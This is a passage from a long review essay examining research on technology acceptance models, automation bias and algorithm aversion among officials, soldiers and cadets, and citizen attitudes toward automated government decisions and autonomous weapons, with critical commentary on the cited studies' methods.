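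Trust had a pooled correlation of 0.57 with intention, almost the same as performance expectancy at 0.59. These are averages, though, and Hooda and colleagues estimated that the correlation between performance expectancy and intention ranges from 0.22 to 0.96 across most settings. Usefulness might therefore almost entirely determine whether people intend to use one service but have rather little effect for another.

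The result for use rests on little data. Hooda and colleagues found 68 correlations between performance expectancy and intention, but only seven between intention and use and four between trust and use. Their original model fitted badly, with a standard measure of misfit at 0.252 when the usual ceiling is 0.08. They added four paths, one at a time, where the data indicated that a path was missing, until the misfit fell to 0.044. Three of the four lead to or from trust, including the direct path from trust to use. These paths are plausible, but they still need to be tested on new data, because a model adjusted to fit one set of correlations will fit that set well.

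Trust in an online service can have several sources. *Trust, Risk, Privacy and Security in e-Government Use* (Gupta, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) used the findings of 68 studies to model trust as depending on trust in government, trust in the internet, perceived risk, and perceived privacy and security. This separates people who distrust a ministry from people who trust it but fear hackers. Better encryption might reassure the second group but would do little for the first. Four of the five researchers also worked on the 90-study analysis, and both analyses draw on the literature on e-government adoption, so they should not count as two independent confirmations that trust matters.

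Studies of AI in government services published between 2019 and early 2025 mostly follow the same design and deal mainly with chatbots that answer questions or guide people through a form. TAM is the most common framework, and usefulness, ease of use and trust again come out as important. Very few researchers measured what people did afterwards. Respondents worried about privacy, and some about losing control when a system makes decisions. Having a program refuse one's claim is very different from asking a chatbot about passport fees, and experiments that present people with automated decisions are a better way to study such refusals.

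### Estonian officers and unmanned vehicles

Military tests of these models are rare. Saremat (2021), in *Tehnoloogia kasutamise kavatsust mõjutavate faktorite analüüs* (roughly, "an analysis of factors affecting the intention to use technology"), applied TAM to unmanned ground vehicles. In 2020 he invited all 702 officers and cadets in Estonia's land forces, military headquarters and military academy to take part, and 344 replied. Respondents first read a description of a tracked or wheeled robot that can follow a set route, by itself or under remote control, and carry sensors or weapons.

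Perceived usefulness had the largest effect on intention, with a standardised coefficient of 0.47. Age followed at 0.22, ease of use at 0.18 and a general tendency to trust technology at 0.13. Saremat reports that a structural equation model, which allows for measurement error in the survey scales, explained 48% of the variance in intention. An ordinary regression on the same four factors explained about 30%.

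Older officers were more willing to use the vehicles, whereas studies of self-driving cars have tended to find older people less willing. Age and rank are closely correlated in an army (0.80 in this sample), but rank had no significant effect of its own in the regression. Saremat suggests comparing officers of the same rank and different ages. Perceived risk affected intention only through ease of use, since officers who saw the vehicles as risky also expected them to be harder to use.

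What "intention" and "risk" meant in this study depends on which questions were kept after the analysis. Saremat started with six intention items, one for each function of an army in combat, and dropped three that did not fit statistically with the rest. One of these was about supply, although armies use such vehicles mainly for logistics. The remaining items were about firepower, reconnaissance and manoeuvre. He also dropped three of the six risk items, including the statement that using the vehicles could endanger human life. He thought respondents might have read it as referring to their own troops, the enemy or the operator. This ambiguity matters for judging whether officers would accept an armed robot, and the final risk scale can't resolve it.

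Saremat acknowledges that the survey also left out ethics, social influence and actual use. Leaving out social influence is a serious gap when studying an organisation whose members follow orders, because Venkatesh and colleagues found that it matters when use is mandatory. Saremat worked for Milrem Robotics, an Estonian company that makes unmanned ground vehicles. The study gives reasonable evidence that TAM's two beliefs predict officers' stated willingness to use a robot, much as they do for office software. But officers weren't asked who should choose the robot's targets, so a high score doesn't mean they consent to delegating that choice.

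Hooda and colleagues concluded that usefulness and ease of use build trust in e-government. Saremat's model reverses that order, with trust making people see a technology as useful and easy to use, and it also fits its data acceptably. Both could be right, because the two studies measured different kinds of trust. Even so, surveys that measure all these beliefs at once can do little to show which comes first.

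### The critics of 2007

By 2007 TAM was so dominant that an information systems journal devoted a special issue to whether it had become an obstacle. Richard Bagozzi, who had helped Davis test the model in 1989, was among the critics. He argued that its simplicity, which admirers saw as its great strength, was its main weakness. People use a tool to reach some further goal, and between intending and acting they make plans, meet obstacles and change their minds, none of which appears in TAM. He also objected that the model treats adoption as an individual choice when people often decide as a group. He criticized UTAUT too, counting 41 predictors of intention and at least eight of use. The 2003 equations do contain that many terms when all the combinations of moderators are written out.

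Izak Benbasat and Henri Barki accepted that people use what they find useful, but objected that researchers had repeatedly confirmed this without asking what makes a system useful. Designers could learn very little from the finding. Benbasat and Barki also thought that researchers had extended TAM in so many directions that the field had become confused while appearing to make progress. They wanted a richer idea of "use" than hours or frequency.

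Venkatesh, Davis and Morris defended the field in the same special issue. They compared it with research on job satisfaction and on the theory of planned behaviour, judged that it had made good progress, and called for more work on how organisations can change people's beliefs about a system. An extension of TAM that Venkatesh and Davis published in 2000 partly answers the complaint about usefulness. It traces perceived usefulness to other beliefs, such as how relevant the system is to the job and how good its output is.

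Defenders of technology acceptance models have a good case when the aim is to predict whether staff will accept a new program. A short questionnaire that explains a third or more of the variance in intention is cheap and better than a manager's hunch. Benbasat and Barki's objection is harder to answer when the models are used to judge a government system, because two officials may give a risk-scoring tool the same rating for usefulness, one because it finds real overpayments and the other because it clears the backlog.

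### People under orders and people who never touch the tool

TAM's typical user can decline a tool meant to help with their own work, but officials often can't. Three of UTAUT's six test sites did make the system compulsory. At one of these, in public administration, 38 accountants had to keep their organisation's books on a new system. Across the first two compulsory sites, intention predicted use about as well as it did where use was voluntary, presumably because staff who have to use a program can still decide how much time to spend on it.

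Governments can remove that freedom too. If caseworkers can't open a claim in a benefits system until it has displayed a risk score, every caseworker uses the tool on every claim. The second equation then has no differences in use between people to predict. A log showing 100% use wouldn't be evidence that any caseworker approved of the tool.

People still differ in what they do with the output. One caseworker might spend five hours a week with the tool and copy every score into the file, while a colleague spends the same five hours and overrules half of them. Under UTAUT, the two would count as identical users, although the outcomes for claimants would differ greatly. Experiments on reliance can measure how people use the output by comparing their decisions with and without a machine's advice.

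The models fit the people a system assesses even less well. Performance expectancy concerns the respondent's own productivity, and one of its items is about the chance of getting a raise. A claimant scored by a tool cannot sensibly answer such questions, because it is the caseworker who uses the tool. Questions about whether a system is easy to learn also make no sense for someone a targeting system has classified as hostile.

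Claimants can use one part of a system and be subject to another, which makes survey results easy to misread. Clients in New Zealand's automated benefit reviews use an online form, which they may well find quick and easy, but they do not use the part of the program that suspends payments. A ministry that surveyed them about the form could accurately report high acceptance without learning anything about how they regard the suspensions.

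Acceptance research also tends to treat non-use as the problem. Davis and colleagues hoped to help managers with underused technology, and Venkatesh and colleagues recommend their model for designing training and marketing aimed at people less inclined to adopt a system. This makes sense for a word processor, but a caseworker who ignores a risk-scoring tool may have noticed that it keeps flagging families who have only moved house. If the department responds with more training and a talk with her manager, it may get her to use the tool without finding out what was wrong with it.

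## When do officials and soldiers follow a machine's advice?

Whether a caseworker is right to ignore a risk score depends on whether the score is right. Psychologists use the term automation bias for following a system's output more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion for rejecting the output even where it is the better guide. The second term caught on after 2015, when Berkeley Dietvorst and two colleagues found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even if the algorithm had forecast better.

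*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two kinds of error that automation bias can cause. In an error of commission, a person follows a machine's wrong output. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. The paper includes the British Post Office scandal as a case of automation bias, although the software was not AI. A faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local post offices, because those in charge found mass embezzlement easier to believe than a software fault.

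### Counting the switches

To measure both biases, researchers usually ask participants to answer a question alone, give them advice from a person or an algorithm, and then let them keep or change their answer. Because the researchers know the right answer, they can tell whether each change was an improvement. When the advice contradicts the first answer, there are four possible outcomes.

| | The participant switches | The participant keeps the first answer |
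|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| The advice is wrong | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

How often people switch to a machine's answer is a poor measure of how well they use its advice. Suppose two caseworkers each disagree with a risk-scoring tool on 100 claims, and the tool is right about 60 of them. Both switch to the tool's answer 60 times. The first switches on 50 of the 60 claims where the tool is right and on 10 of the 40 where it is wrong, so she makes 80 correct decisions. The second switches at random, on 36 claims where the tool is right and 24 where it is wrong. He makes 52 correct decisions, fewer than the 60 he would have made by always following the tool.

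### A little knowledge of AI

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment of this kind on a military task, a survey of about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to say whether a military aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, judging by the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds a supposed teammate then offered advice. The survey described this teammate as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

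Horowitz and Kahn expected a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. On this theory, people with no background in AI avoid it, those with a little rely on it too much, and those with a lot rely on it about as much as they should. Horowitz and Kahn combined participants' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into an index from 0 to 1. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20% at the bottom of the index, rose to 25% in the middle and fell to 16% at the top.

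The falling half of this curve is based on much less data than the rising half. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31, but the peak calculated from the published coefficients is at about 0.42. The highest score in the sample was 0.86, where the same coefficients give a switching rate of about 19%. The curve reaches 16% only at a score of 1, which no participant had. In the unadjusted averages, switching does decline and level off among people with more background in AI, so some of the fall is probably real. But the most knowledgeable people in the sample may have switched about as often as those who knew nothing.

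The curve also doesn't distinguish switches that corrected a mistake from those that introduced one. Horowitz and Kahn have more direct evidence that knowledge helps. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

"Bias" is a harsh word for some of the bad switches, since participants got an average of only 2.65 practice rounds out of 5 right, and guessing would have given them 2.5. It makes sense for someone who can't tell the aircraft apart to defer to a highly trained teammate, even if the advice proves wrong. Participants seem to have reasoned roughly this way. Those who got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% of the time for those who got every round right.

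### Cadets at West Point

Soldiers might do better than the public because they train for such decisions, or worse because they work under time pressure and learn to rely on equipment. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested this in *What is Human in Judgment?* by giving the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They invited 529 cadets and compared the 236 who completed the task with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

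The analysis covers the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. In trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. Both figures are low partly because they include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated error rate was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, in a regression that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% and 15.0% to 21.3%, do not overlap.

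The true gap may be even larger, because only participants who first gave a right answer could be talked out of it, and cadets gave right answers more often (77% in the practice rounds, against 52% for the public). If those rates held in the main rounds, members of the public who started with a right answer abandoned it after wrong advice about 35% of the time, and cadets did so about 11% of the time.

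Kahn and colleagues also report nearly identical rates of algorithm aversion, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public. They infer that whatever protects cadets from bad advice doesn't make them more willing to take good advice. The reported rates don't support this inference, and how averse either group was to good advice remains unknown. The cadets had 516 of these trials, and the AI was right in about half of them, or about 258. Kahn and colleagues count 229 of those as aversion. Cadets could have rejected correct advice that often only if they had misidentified nearly nine aircraft in ten before hearing from the AI. The count must therefore include many cases in which cadets had already given the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed.

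The comparison has other weaknesses. The public took the survey in 2022, mostly before ChatGPT was released, and the cadets took it three years later. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because the aircraft task doesn't depend on knowledge of technology and most people still know little about AI. But Horowitz and Kahn themselves theorize that background in AI changes how people respond to its advice, and chatbots gave many people some of that background between 2022 and 2025. The public sample also came from nine countries and was 43% male, whereas the cadets attended one American academy and were 72% male. A sample of American students from 2025 would have been a better match.

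Even a perfect match would not show that training caused the difference, because West Point selects its cadets and these ones volunteered for the survey. Background in AI also did not predict who followed wrong advice once the regression controlled for which group people belonged to. This weakens the idea that cadets did better because they had learned more about AI, although the regression tested only for a linear effect and could have missed a curved one. Cadets are also not serving officers, and Horowitz told Defense One that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now", according to *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026).

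### Is it the machine or the advice?

The cadets' overall switching rate was almost the same whether the advice came from an AI (6.5%) or a human analyst (6.1%). They switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing. Relying on testing is sensible in real life, but it didn't help the cadets because both kinds of adviser in the experiment were equally likely to be wrong. An army that certified its systems carelessly could mislead the officers who take certification seriously.

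Some researchers define automation bias as following a machine more readily than a person who gives the same advice. By that standard, the cadets showed no automation bias. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc used this stricter test in the Netherlands. They showed participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence, and told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert.

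In a second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc varied the teacher's ethnic background and found that participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern they call selective adherence. Again, it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. An average switching rate would hide this pattern. An official who follows 80% of unfavourable predictions about one group and 40% of those about another, equally large group averages 60%.

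When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the design with Dutch civil servants, they again found no automation bias, but they found no selective adherence either. The experiment took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and they suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to the danger. This explanation is plausible but hard to test without a similar group from before the scandal. So far, experiments have found selective adherence among Dutch members of the public but not among Dutch officials.

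### Social workers with real cases

Participants in all these experiments knew that their answers had no real consequences. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) instead studied real decisions by child protection workers in a US county, who often had only minutes to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Teams of about five met each weekday morning and sent an investigator in roughly 30% of cases. For a random selection of families, the team could choose to look at an algorithm's score from 1 to 20, which predicted how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years. The sample size was 4,681. Teams looked at the score in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

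Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams had access to the score, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The teams did not choose whom to investigate by score alone. Grimon and Mills analysed the teams' notes and concluded that the tool saved workers from having to search through a family's history and drew their attention to what had changed since. They also think workers were judging where a visit would do most good, whereas the algorithm predicted only risk. A high-risk family may already have all the help an investigation could bring.

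An experiment that counted how often people switched to the algorithm's advice would have wrongly classed a team as algorithm-averse if it saw a score of 19 and didn't investigate, and the child later entered foster care. The score predicted something other than what the team had to decide. Comparing children's injuries with and without the tool avoids this problem because no one has to judge which individual decisions were right.

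Grimon and Mills also estimate that workers with the tool did better than the algorithm would have done alone. This estimate is less certain than the fall in injuries, because legal and practical constraints ruled out a trial in which the algorithm made the decisions itself. The findings on race are the opposite of what selective adherence would predict. With the tool, teams investigated low-scoring Black children much less often, at about the same rate as other low-scoring children, with no detectable increase in harm. However, Black children made up only 4% of the sample, and Grimon and Mills advise caution.

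A trial like this may not predict how workers will behave once they have the tool for every case. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) describes three ways people may change as they use an algorithm more. They may follow it too readily, grow tired of its alerts and ignore them, or learn when to trust it. If a trial randomises which decisions come with advice, each worker sees the advice only some of the time, so these changes happen more slowly than they would in normal use.

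Suppose a worker follows the advice half the time at first and becomes 0.1 percentage points more likely to follow it each time she sees it. If she sees it in every case, she will follow it 90% of the time after 400 cases. In a trial that shows the advice in half of the cases, she would have seen it only 200 times by then and would follow it 70% of the time. The trial would therefore underestimate her reliance by 20 points, and the gap would keep growing until a worker who always sees the advice followed it every time. Grimon and Mills randomised by family, so their trial could have this problem, although the direction of any error depends on whether workers were becoming more or less likely to follow the advice.

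### Two missile systems

Organisations also teach people how much to rely on a machine. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's AEGIS are air-defence systems that can either identify a threat for a person to engage or launch missiles automatically unless a person stops them. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compared how the two services used them. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode, and critics said Patriot training emphasised rote drills over judgement. The Navy gave several sailors the job of identifying each aircraft and warned them in training that parts of the system could fail.

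During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of which killed a total of three coalition personnel. In some of these incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed an attack on a target that the system had misidentified. Formally, the system only supported the operators' decisions, but they had learned to react quickly and trust it, and it had performed well in the 1991 Gulf War.

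The Navy's opposite approach didn't prevent disaster either. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, AEGIS had correctly identified it as a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and the crew had received warnings of an attack. The West Point paper calls this algorithm aversion, saying the crew rejected the system's output, but the account by Kahn and colleagues suggests they failed to take the information in. An experiment that presents advice as one plain sentence can't reproduce that kind of failure.

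These are single accidents with many causes, so they can't show which service's approach was safer. But they make it hard to generalise from cadets working alone at a screen. A cadet with good judgement could later join a unit whose standing orders favour relying on the machine, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that such orders could produce too much reliance even if no individual were biased.

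### What officers say they trust

Senior officers write many of those orders and choose much of the equipment, so their attitudes matter even if they never operate it. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The survey used a conjoint experiment, a market research method in which people rate imaginary products whose features vary at random. Each officer rated their trust in nine versions of a military AI technology, on a scale from strong distrust to strong trust. The versions varied in nine features, including purpose, precision, degree of autonomy and the number of civilian casualties.

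Each feature varies independently of the others, so comparing averages isolates its effect. On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' trust averaged 0.59 across all the fully autonomous versions and 0.68 across those that shared control with a person, so full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09. The table shows this effect and three others, and converts each into points on the original five-point scale.

| Feature | Change | Effect on trust (0 to 1) | In points (1 to 5) |
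|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | From shared control to full autonomy | −0.09 | −0.36 |
| Precision | From moderate to maximum | +0.11 | +0.44 |
| Civilian casualties | From 0–2 to the highest number | −0.31 | −1.24 |
| Regulation | From none to international | +0.09 | +0.36 |

The size of each effect depends on the range of values the survey offered, so a casualty effect three times as large as the autonomy effect does not mean that officers care three times as much about civilian casualties. A smaller maximum number of casualties would probably have produced a smaller effect. Trust averaged 0.67 under international rules and 0.66 under American ones, so the effect of regulation depended little on whether the rules were international. Whether the technology operated on the ground, in the air or in space made no clear difference, and neither did which other countries had adopted it.

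Lushenko asked officers to consider "a large war involving the United States" in which the Army adopts "a new AI-enabled military technology" against a peer adversary. In this scenario the war has already begun, and the technology carries out strikes, gathers intelligence, relays communications or protects troops. The description doesn't mention it advising a president or a general on whether to fight. Yet Lushenko presents the results as findings about trust in AI for strategic-level decisions, such as whether to use force abroad.

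Lushenko argues that attitudes probably carry over from one level of war to another, because senior officers have to connect battlefield operations to strategic aims. He cites a study in which British officers drew on a similar set of factors at every level. But he also cites research showing that service members distinguish between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room, which suggests that the same officer could trust one and distrust the other. He accepts that researchers who doubt the link could add scenarios about deterrence or ending a war. Until somebody does, the results are good evidence about which battlefield technologies these officers favour, but very weak evidence about their attitudes to AI advice on strategy.

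Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. But the officers rated the technology after learning how many civilians and soldiers it had harmed or saved. Because they already knew the outcome, they did not have to rely on trust, so the largest effect in the survey may mostly measure disapproval of a bad result.

Lushenko also argues that his findings contradict claims that soldiers defer to machines uncritically. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Such statements are evidence of what officers believe when they have time to think, but officers might still defer under pressure. The survey couldn't measure this because it gave them no advice to follow or reject.

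### Wanting a system and using it well

Acceptance models such as UTAUT don't cover how well people rely on a system, and the West Point data show that this can differ widely from how much they want to use it. Cadets and the public were about equally interested in using AI in their daily lives, with those who agreed outnumbering those who disagreed by just over 50 percentage points in both groups. But cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. They were also more likely to find AI exciting and less likely to think it more accurate than people. In the regression, a person's general attitude to AI did not significantly predict whether they would follow its wrong advice.

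Some features that make people accept a system may also make them rely on it less wisely. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who reported that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Users rate a tool that is nearly always right as useful and have little reason to keep checking it. The tool may still be worth buying, because it also gives them fewer wrong answers to follow. If a tool's error rate falls from 20% to 5% while the share of its errors that caseworkers accept rises from 30% to 60%, wrong advice misleads them in 3% of cases instead of 6%. But they will then catch only 40% of the remaining errors, down from 70%, so a department that counts on them as a safeguard will have a weaker one than before.

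A department could test this by mixing old claims with known answers into the normal workload, having the tool give wrong advice on some of them, and recording how often caseworkers notice. It would have to keep decisions on these test claims from reaching any claimant. To detect errors of omission, it would also need to include claims that the tool should have flagged but didn't. The West Point cadets never faced this situation because their teammate always either gave an opinion or could not be reached.

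## When do citizens accept decisions made about them by a machine?

Citizens are most willing to accept automated decisions when the work is routine and the machine seems faster or more accurate than the officials it replaces. Support falls when they hear that nobody could correct its mistakes, and it is low for machines that would take over political choices or kill without a person's approval. Most of the evidence comes from people answering questions about situations they have never been in. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviews 251 publications on public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60% relied on surveys and 12.4% on survey experiments, and only 21 publications dealt with public administration.

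### A faster tax office

In a British experiment, Wuttke and colleagues tested how citizens react when a government hands routine decisions to AI. They recruited 1,201 people from an online panel and analysed the answers of 1,198. Each person read three short invented descriptions of how their country handles tax returns, welfare applications and bail. For each area, the researchers randomly assigned one of five versions. One described people doing the work, and another described an AI system doing it and the benefits that followed. The other three repeated the favourable text about AI and added a paragraph saying that the state could no longer take the work back (dependency), that citizens could hardly challenge a decision (contestability), or that nobody understood how the system reached its decisions (assessability).

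After each description, people rated statements on a scale from 1 to 7. One of the two statements on trust was "you can trust the government to make quick and good decisions", and one of the two on control was "we are losing control over the important decisions of government".

| Version | Trust in government | Sense of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| People do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI does it, with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
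| The same, plus dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| The same, plus contestability | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| The same, plus assessability | 2.66 | 5.43 |

Reading about the benefits of AI raised trust by half a point but also made people feel they had less control. Someone can expect a quicker tax refund and still feel that the state has become harder to influence. Adding the paragraph on dependency then lowered trust by a full point. The share of people who scored above the midpoint on lost control was 45.4% when humans did the work and 81.6% in the dependency version. Wuttke and colleagues also give 45.4% as the share of the first group who wanted the state to use more AI, so one of the two figures could be a mistake, but the averages in the table show the same rise in lost control.

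Only 23% of those who read about the benefits wanted more AI. Wuttke and colleagues think the AI use described to them had already largely met their demand. This makes sense, because people who imagine a state that already uses AI can answer that the current level is right. Of those who read about one of the three problems, between 65.6% and 70.5% wanted less AI.

The half-point rise in trust partly reflects how the descriptions portrayed the human officials. In the tax version, officials were slow and made mistakes because the work was tedious, while the AI checked a return in seconds. In the welfare version, officials took four to six weeks to process an application. Participants were then asked whether the government makes "quick" decisions, so some of the increase almost follows from the text. A version with equally fast human officials would have shown how much of the increase was due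 to the machine.

The paragraphs about problems were also one-sided and used strong language to describe failures that had already happened. In the tax version about dependency, the office had laid off its auditors, the AI had made systematic errors with self-employed people, and nobody left could find the cause. The office was "at the mercy of the AI system". Most people would probably lose trust in any government described like this, even if it had used a contractor instead of AI.

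The experiment also does not separate the three problems well. In a pre-test with 301 other people, the dependency paragraph added 1.57 points to agreement that the government could no longer function without AI. The contestability paragraph added 1.31 points, presumably because it also described staff cuts. The three problems could therefore have produced similar results because they all suggest an understaffed office that approves whatever the computer produces.

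The results for welfare alone were weaker. Trust fell by only 0.24 points with dependency and 0.20 with contestability, and neither was statistically significant. The benefits text raised trust by 0.67, more than in the other two areas. Perhaps people did not think even a badly flawed machine was much worse than a six-week wait. Wuttke and colleagues say that the benefits text increased the sense of lost control in every area, but for welfare the increase of 0.23 just missed the usual threshold for significance.

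### Failure by success

Wuttke and colleagues use these results to support their idea of "failure by success". For public opinion, this would mean that trust rises with the early gains, then falls below its starting level once a serious error that nobody can correct comes to light. The experiment's average trust scores would fit this pattern, rising from 3.21 to 3.71 and then falling to 2.70.

But the experiment compared people who had read different texts rather than following anyone through these stages, so it shows how people react to being told about a problem. Wuttke and colleagues acknowledge that they used the descriptions because they could not survey future respondents. They assume that wider use of AI will make its problems better known. This may not happen, because someone who is wrongly refused gets a private letter and may never learn that thousands of others got the same one.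 People may also get used to automated decisions, or the government may improve appeals before the public loses patience.

Some failures become widely known, as Robodebt did. Researchers could test "failure by success" properly by questioning the same New Zealand claimants every year, starting before the ministry automates their reviews and continuing after any error that reaches the news. They would need to compare these claimants with others whose reviews staff still handle, because trust in government also changes for reasons unrelated to AI.

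### From paperwork to parliament

Citizens accept AI more readily in administrative work, such as in a tax office, than in politics. König (2023), in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government*, asked 1,115 Germans to rate six uses of AI from 1 to 5, ranging from routine administrative tasks to taking decisions for politicians and standing for election. Only routine administration scored above the midpoint on average. Even help with preparing political decisions got rather low support. About 10% of people gave a score of 3 or higher to AI that would replace politicians.

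König argues that AI finds the best way to reach a goal already set, whereas democratic politics also has to decide the goals. A program might work out the cheapest way to shorten hospital queues, but people disagree about whether the money should go to schools instead. König therefore expected people's views on AI to depend on what they think democracy is for, and measured support for five ideas of democracy.

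| Idea of democracy | Core belief | Support for AI replacing politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Competing views and continuing challenge to those in power are essential | Lower |
| Populist | Politics should carry out the one true will of the people | Lower |
| Technocratic | Experts should find the best policy | No clear difference |
| Post-democratic | Professional politicians should get on with governing undisturbed | Higher |
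| Majoritarian-relativist | Politics should deliver whatever most people currently want | Higher |

These ideas made little difference to support for AI in administration or as an aid to political decisions. The best predictor of that support was general optimism about AI. The result for technocracy is surprising, because many writers have described government by AI as technocratic. People who want experts in charge may have human experts in mind. Political discontent also explained little, although people satisfied with democracy were somewhat less willing to replace politicians with AI.

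König's model explains 41% of the variance in support for AI in administration but only 16% for AI that replaces politicians, so factors outside the model account for most of the disagreement about replacing them. When König combined all six uses into one scale, the link with liberal democracy was no longer significant. The article appeared online days before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and support may have changed since then because Germans now have far more experience of AI.

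When König asked Germans only about AI taking decisions for politicians, support was very low. Surveys in 2021 by IE University in Spain seem to contradict this. Approval for replacing members of parliament with AI ranged from about 45% in Germany and the Netherlands to 65% in Spain. König points out that the surveys' question combined two proposals, cutting the number of members and giving their seats to an AI, so someone who was fed up with politicians and wanted a smaller parliament could agree without wanting to be governed by a machine.

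Support also depends on whom the machine would replace. In *Ad Machina*, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel reasoned that people in a polarised country might see AI as less partisan than an official from the other side. In the summer of 2024, DiGiuseppe and colleagues surveyed about 2,500 Americans on whether AI should set the base interest rate of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Donald Trump, a Republican, had first appointed its chair, Jerome Powell, and Joe Biden, a Democrat, had reappointed him, so the researchers could truthfully link Powell to either party. People who were told that a president from the other party had appointed Powell supported AI more than those who were told that their own party's president had.

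The estimated effect was as large as 0.6 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.27 to 0.94. It applies only to people whose view of Powell's allegiance changed because of the information. If they made up a quarter of the sample and nobody else reacted, the average effect across the whole sample would be 0.15 standard deviations. The experiment shows that support for AI rises when the other party seems to be in charge, but not that people generally prefer algorithms to political opponents. It also suggests that this support could be unstable, because an election can replace an opponent with an ally.

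### Weapons that choose their own targets

People make a similar distinction between uses of AI in war. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China, Germany and Taiwan, in January 2026. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses were, such as finding supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes and identifying targets for air strikes. In every country, people gave the lowest rating to a system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

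As in König's survey, a general belief in the benefits of AI predicted support best. People who favoured the use of military force were also more supportive. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions was linked to lower support mainly for the fully autonomous weapon, not for military AI as a whole. People who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues had expected the opposite, and suggest that some people may think their own side has to have a dangerous technology.

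Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a similar result from an American poll, in which 48% opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it, but opinions changed when the question said another country was working on them. People can answer the first question by imagining a world without such weapons, but once they are told a rival is developing them, they have to choose between both sides having them and only the rival having them.

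This kind of result started an argument among researchers about a decade ago. Charli Carpenter had found that about 55% of American adults opposed autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, who later co-wrote the aircraft experiments, then found that opposition weakened when he told people the weapons would work better than the alternatives or protect American troops. He concluded in Duck of Minerva's *building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that "context matters". He also suspected that opposition would grow if people heard the weapons were worse than others.

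In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a later study of the risk to civilians, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka asked 999 Americans in June 2022 to imagine a UN-backed operation against insurgents in Nigeria. A commander could attack a suspected training camp with a drone whose human pilot picks the target, or with one that picks the target itself. With no information about errors, only 7% preferred the autonomous drone. The published regression results imply that this rose to about 13% when both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, and to about 60% when the piloted drone was modestly more likely to do so. When the piloted drone was much more likely to make this mistake, the share rose by only about five more points.

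Many people objected to the autonomous drone because they expected it to kill more civilians, and a small advantage in accuracy was enough to change their minds. In a separate survey, 300 Americans guessed that the autonomous drone would misidentify its target 55% of the time and the piloted one 37% of the time. A poll that leaves out error rates may therefore measure this expectation. But roughly a third of people still chose the piloted drone when it was much more dangerous to civilians. They may have wanted a person to decide regardless of the danger, or they may not have believed the figures.

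Telling people that officers would answer for unlawful deaths made no significant difference. In another survey, of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought it would be harder to hold anyone legally accountable for deaths caused by the autonomous drone, but this belief did not predict which drone they preferred. Yet in a 2020 Ipsos poll, 53% of those who opposed such weapons agreed that the weapons would be unaccountable, and 66% that they would cross a moral line. People can sincerely agree with an argument that has little influence on what they choose. One sentence about accountable officers may also have been too little to reassure anyone.

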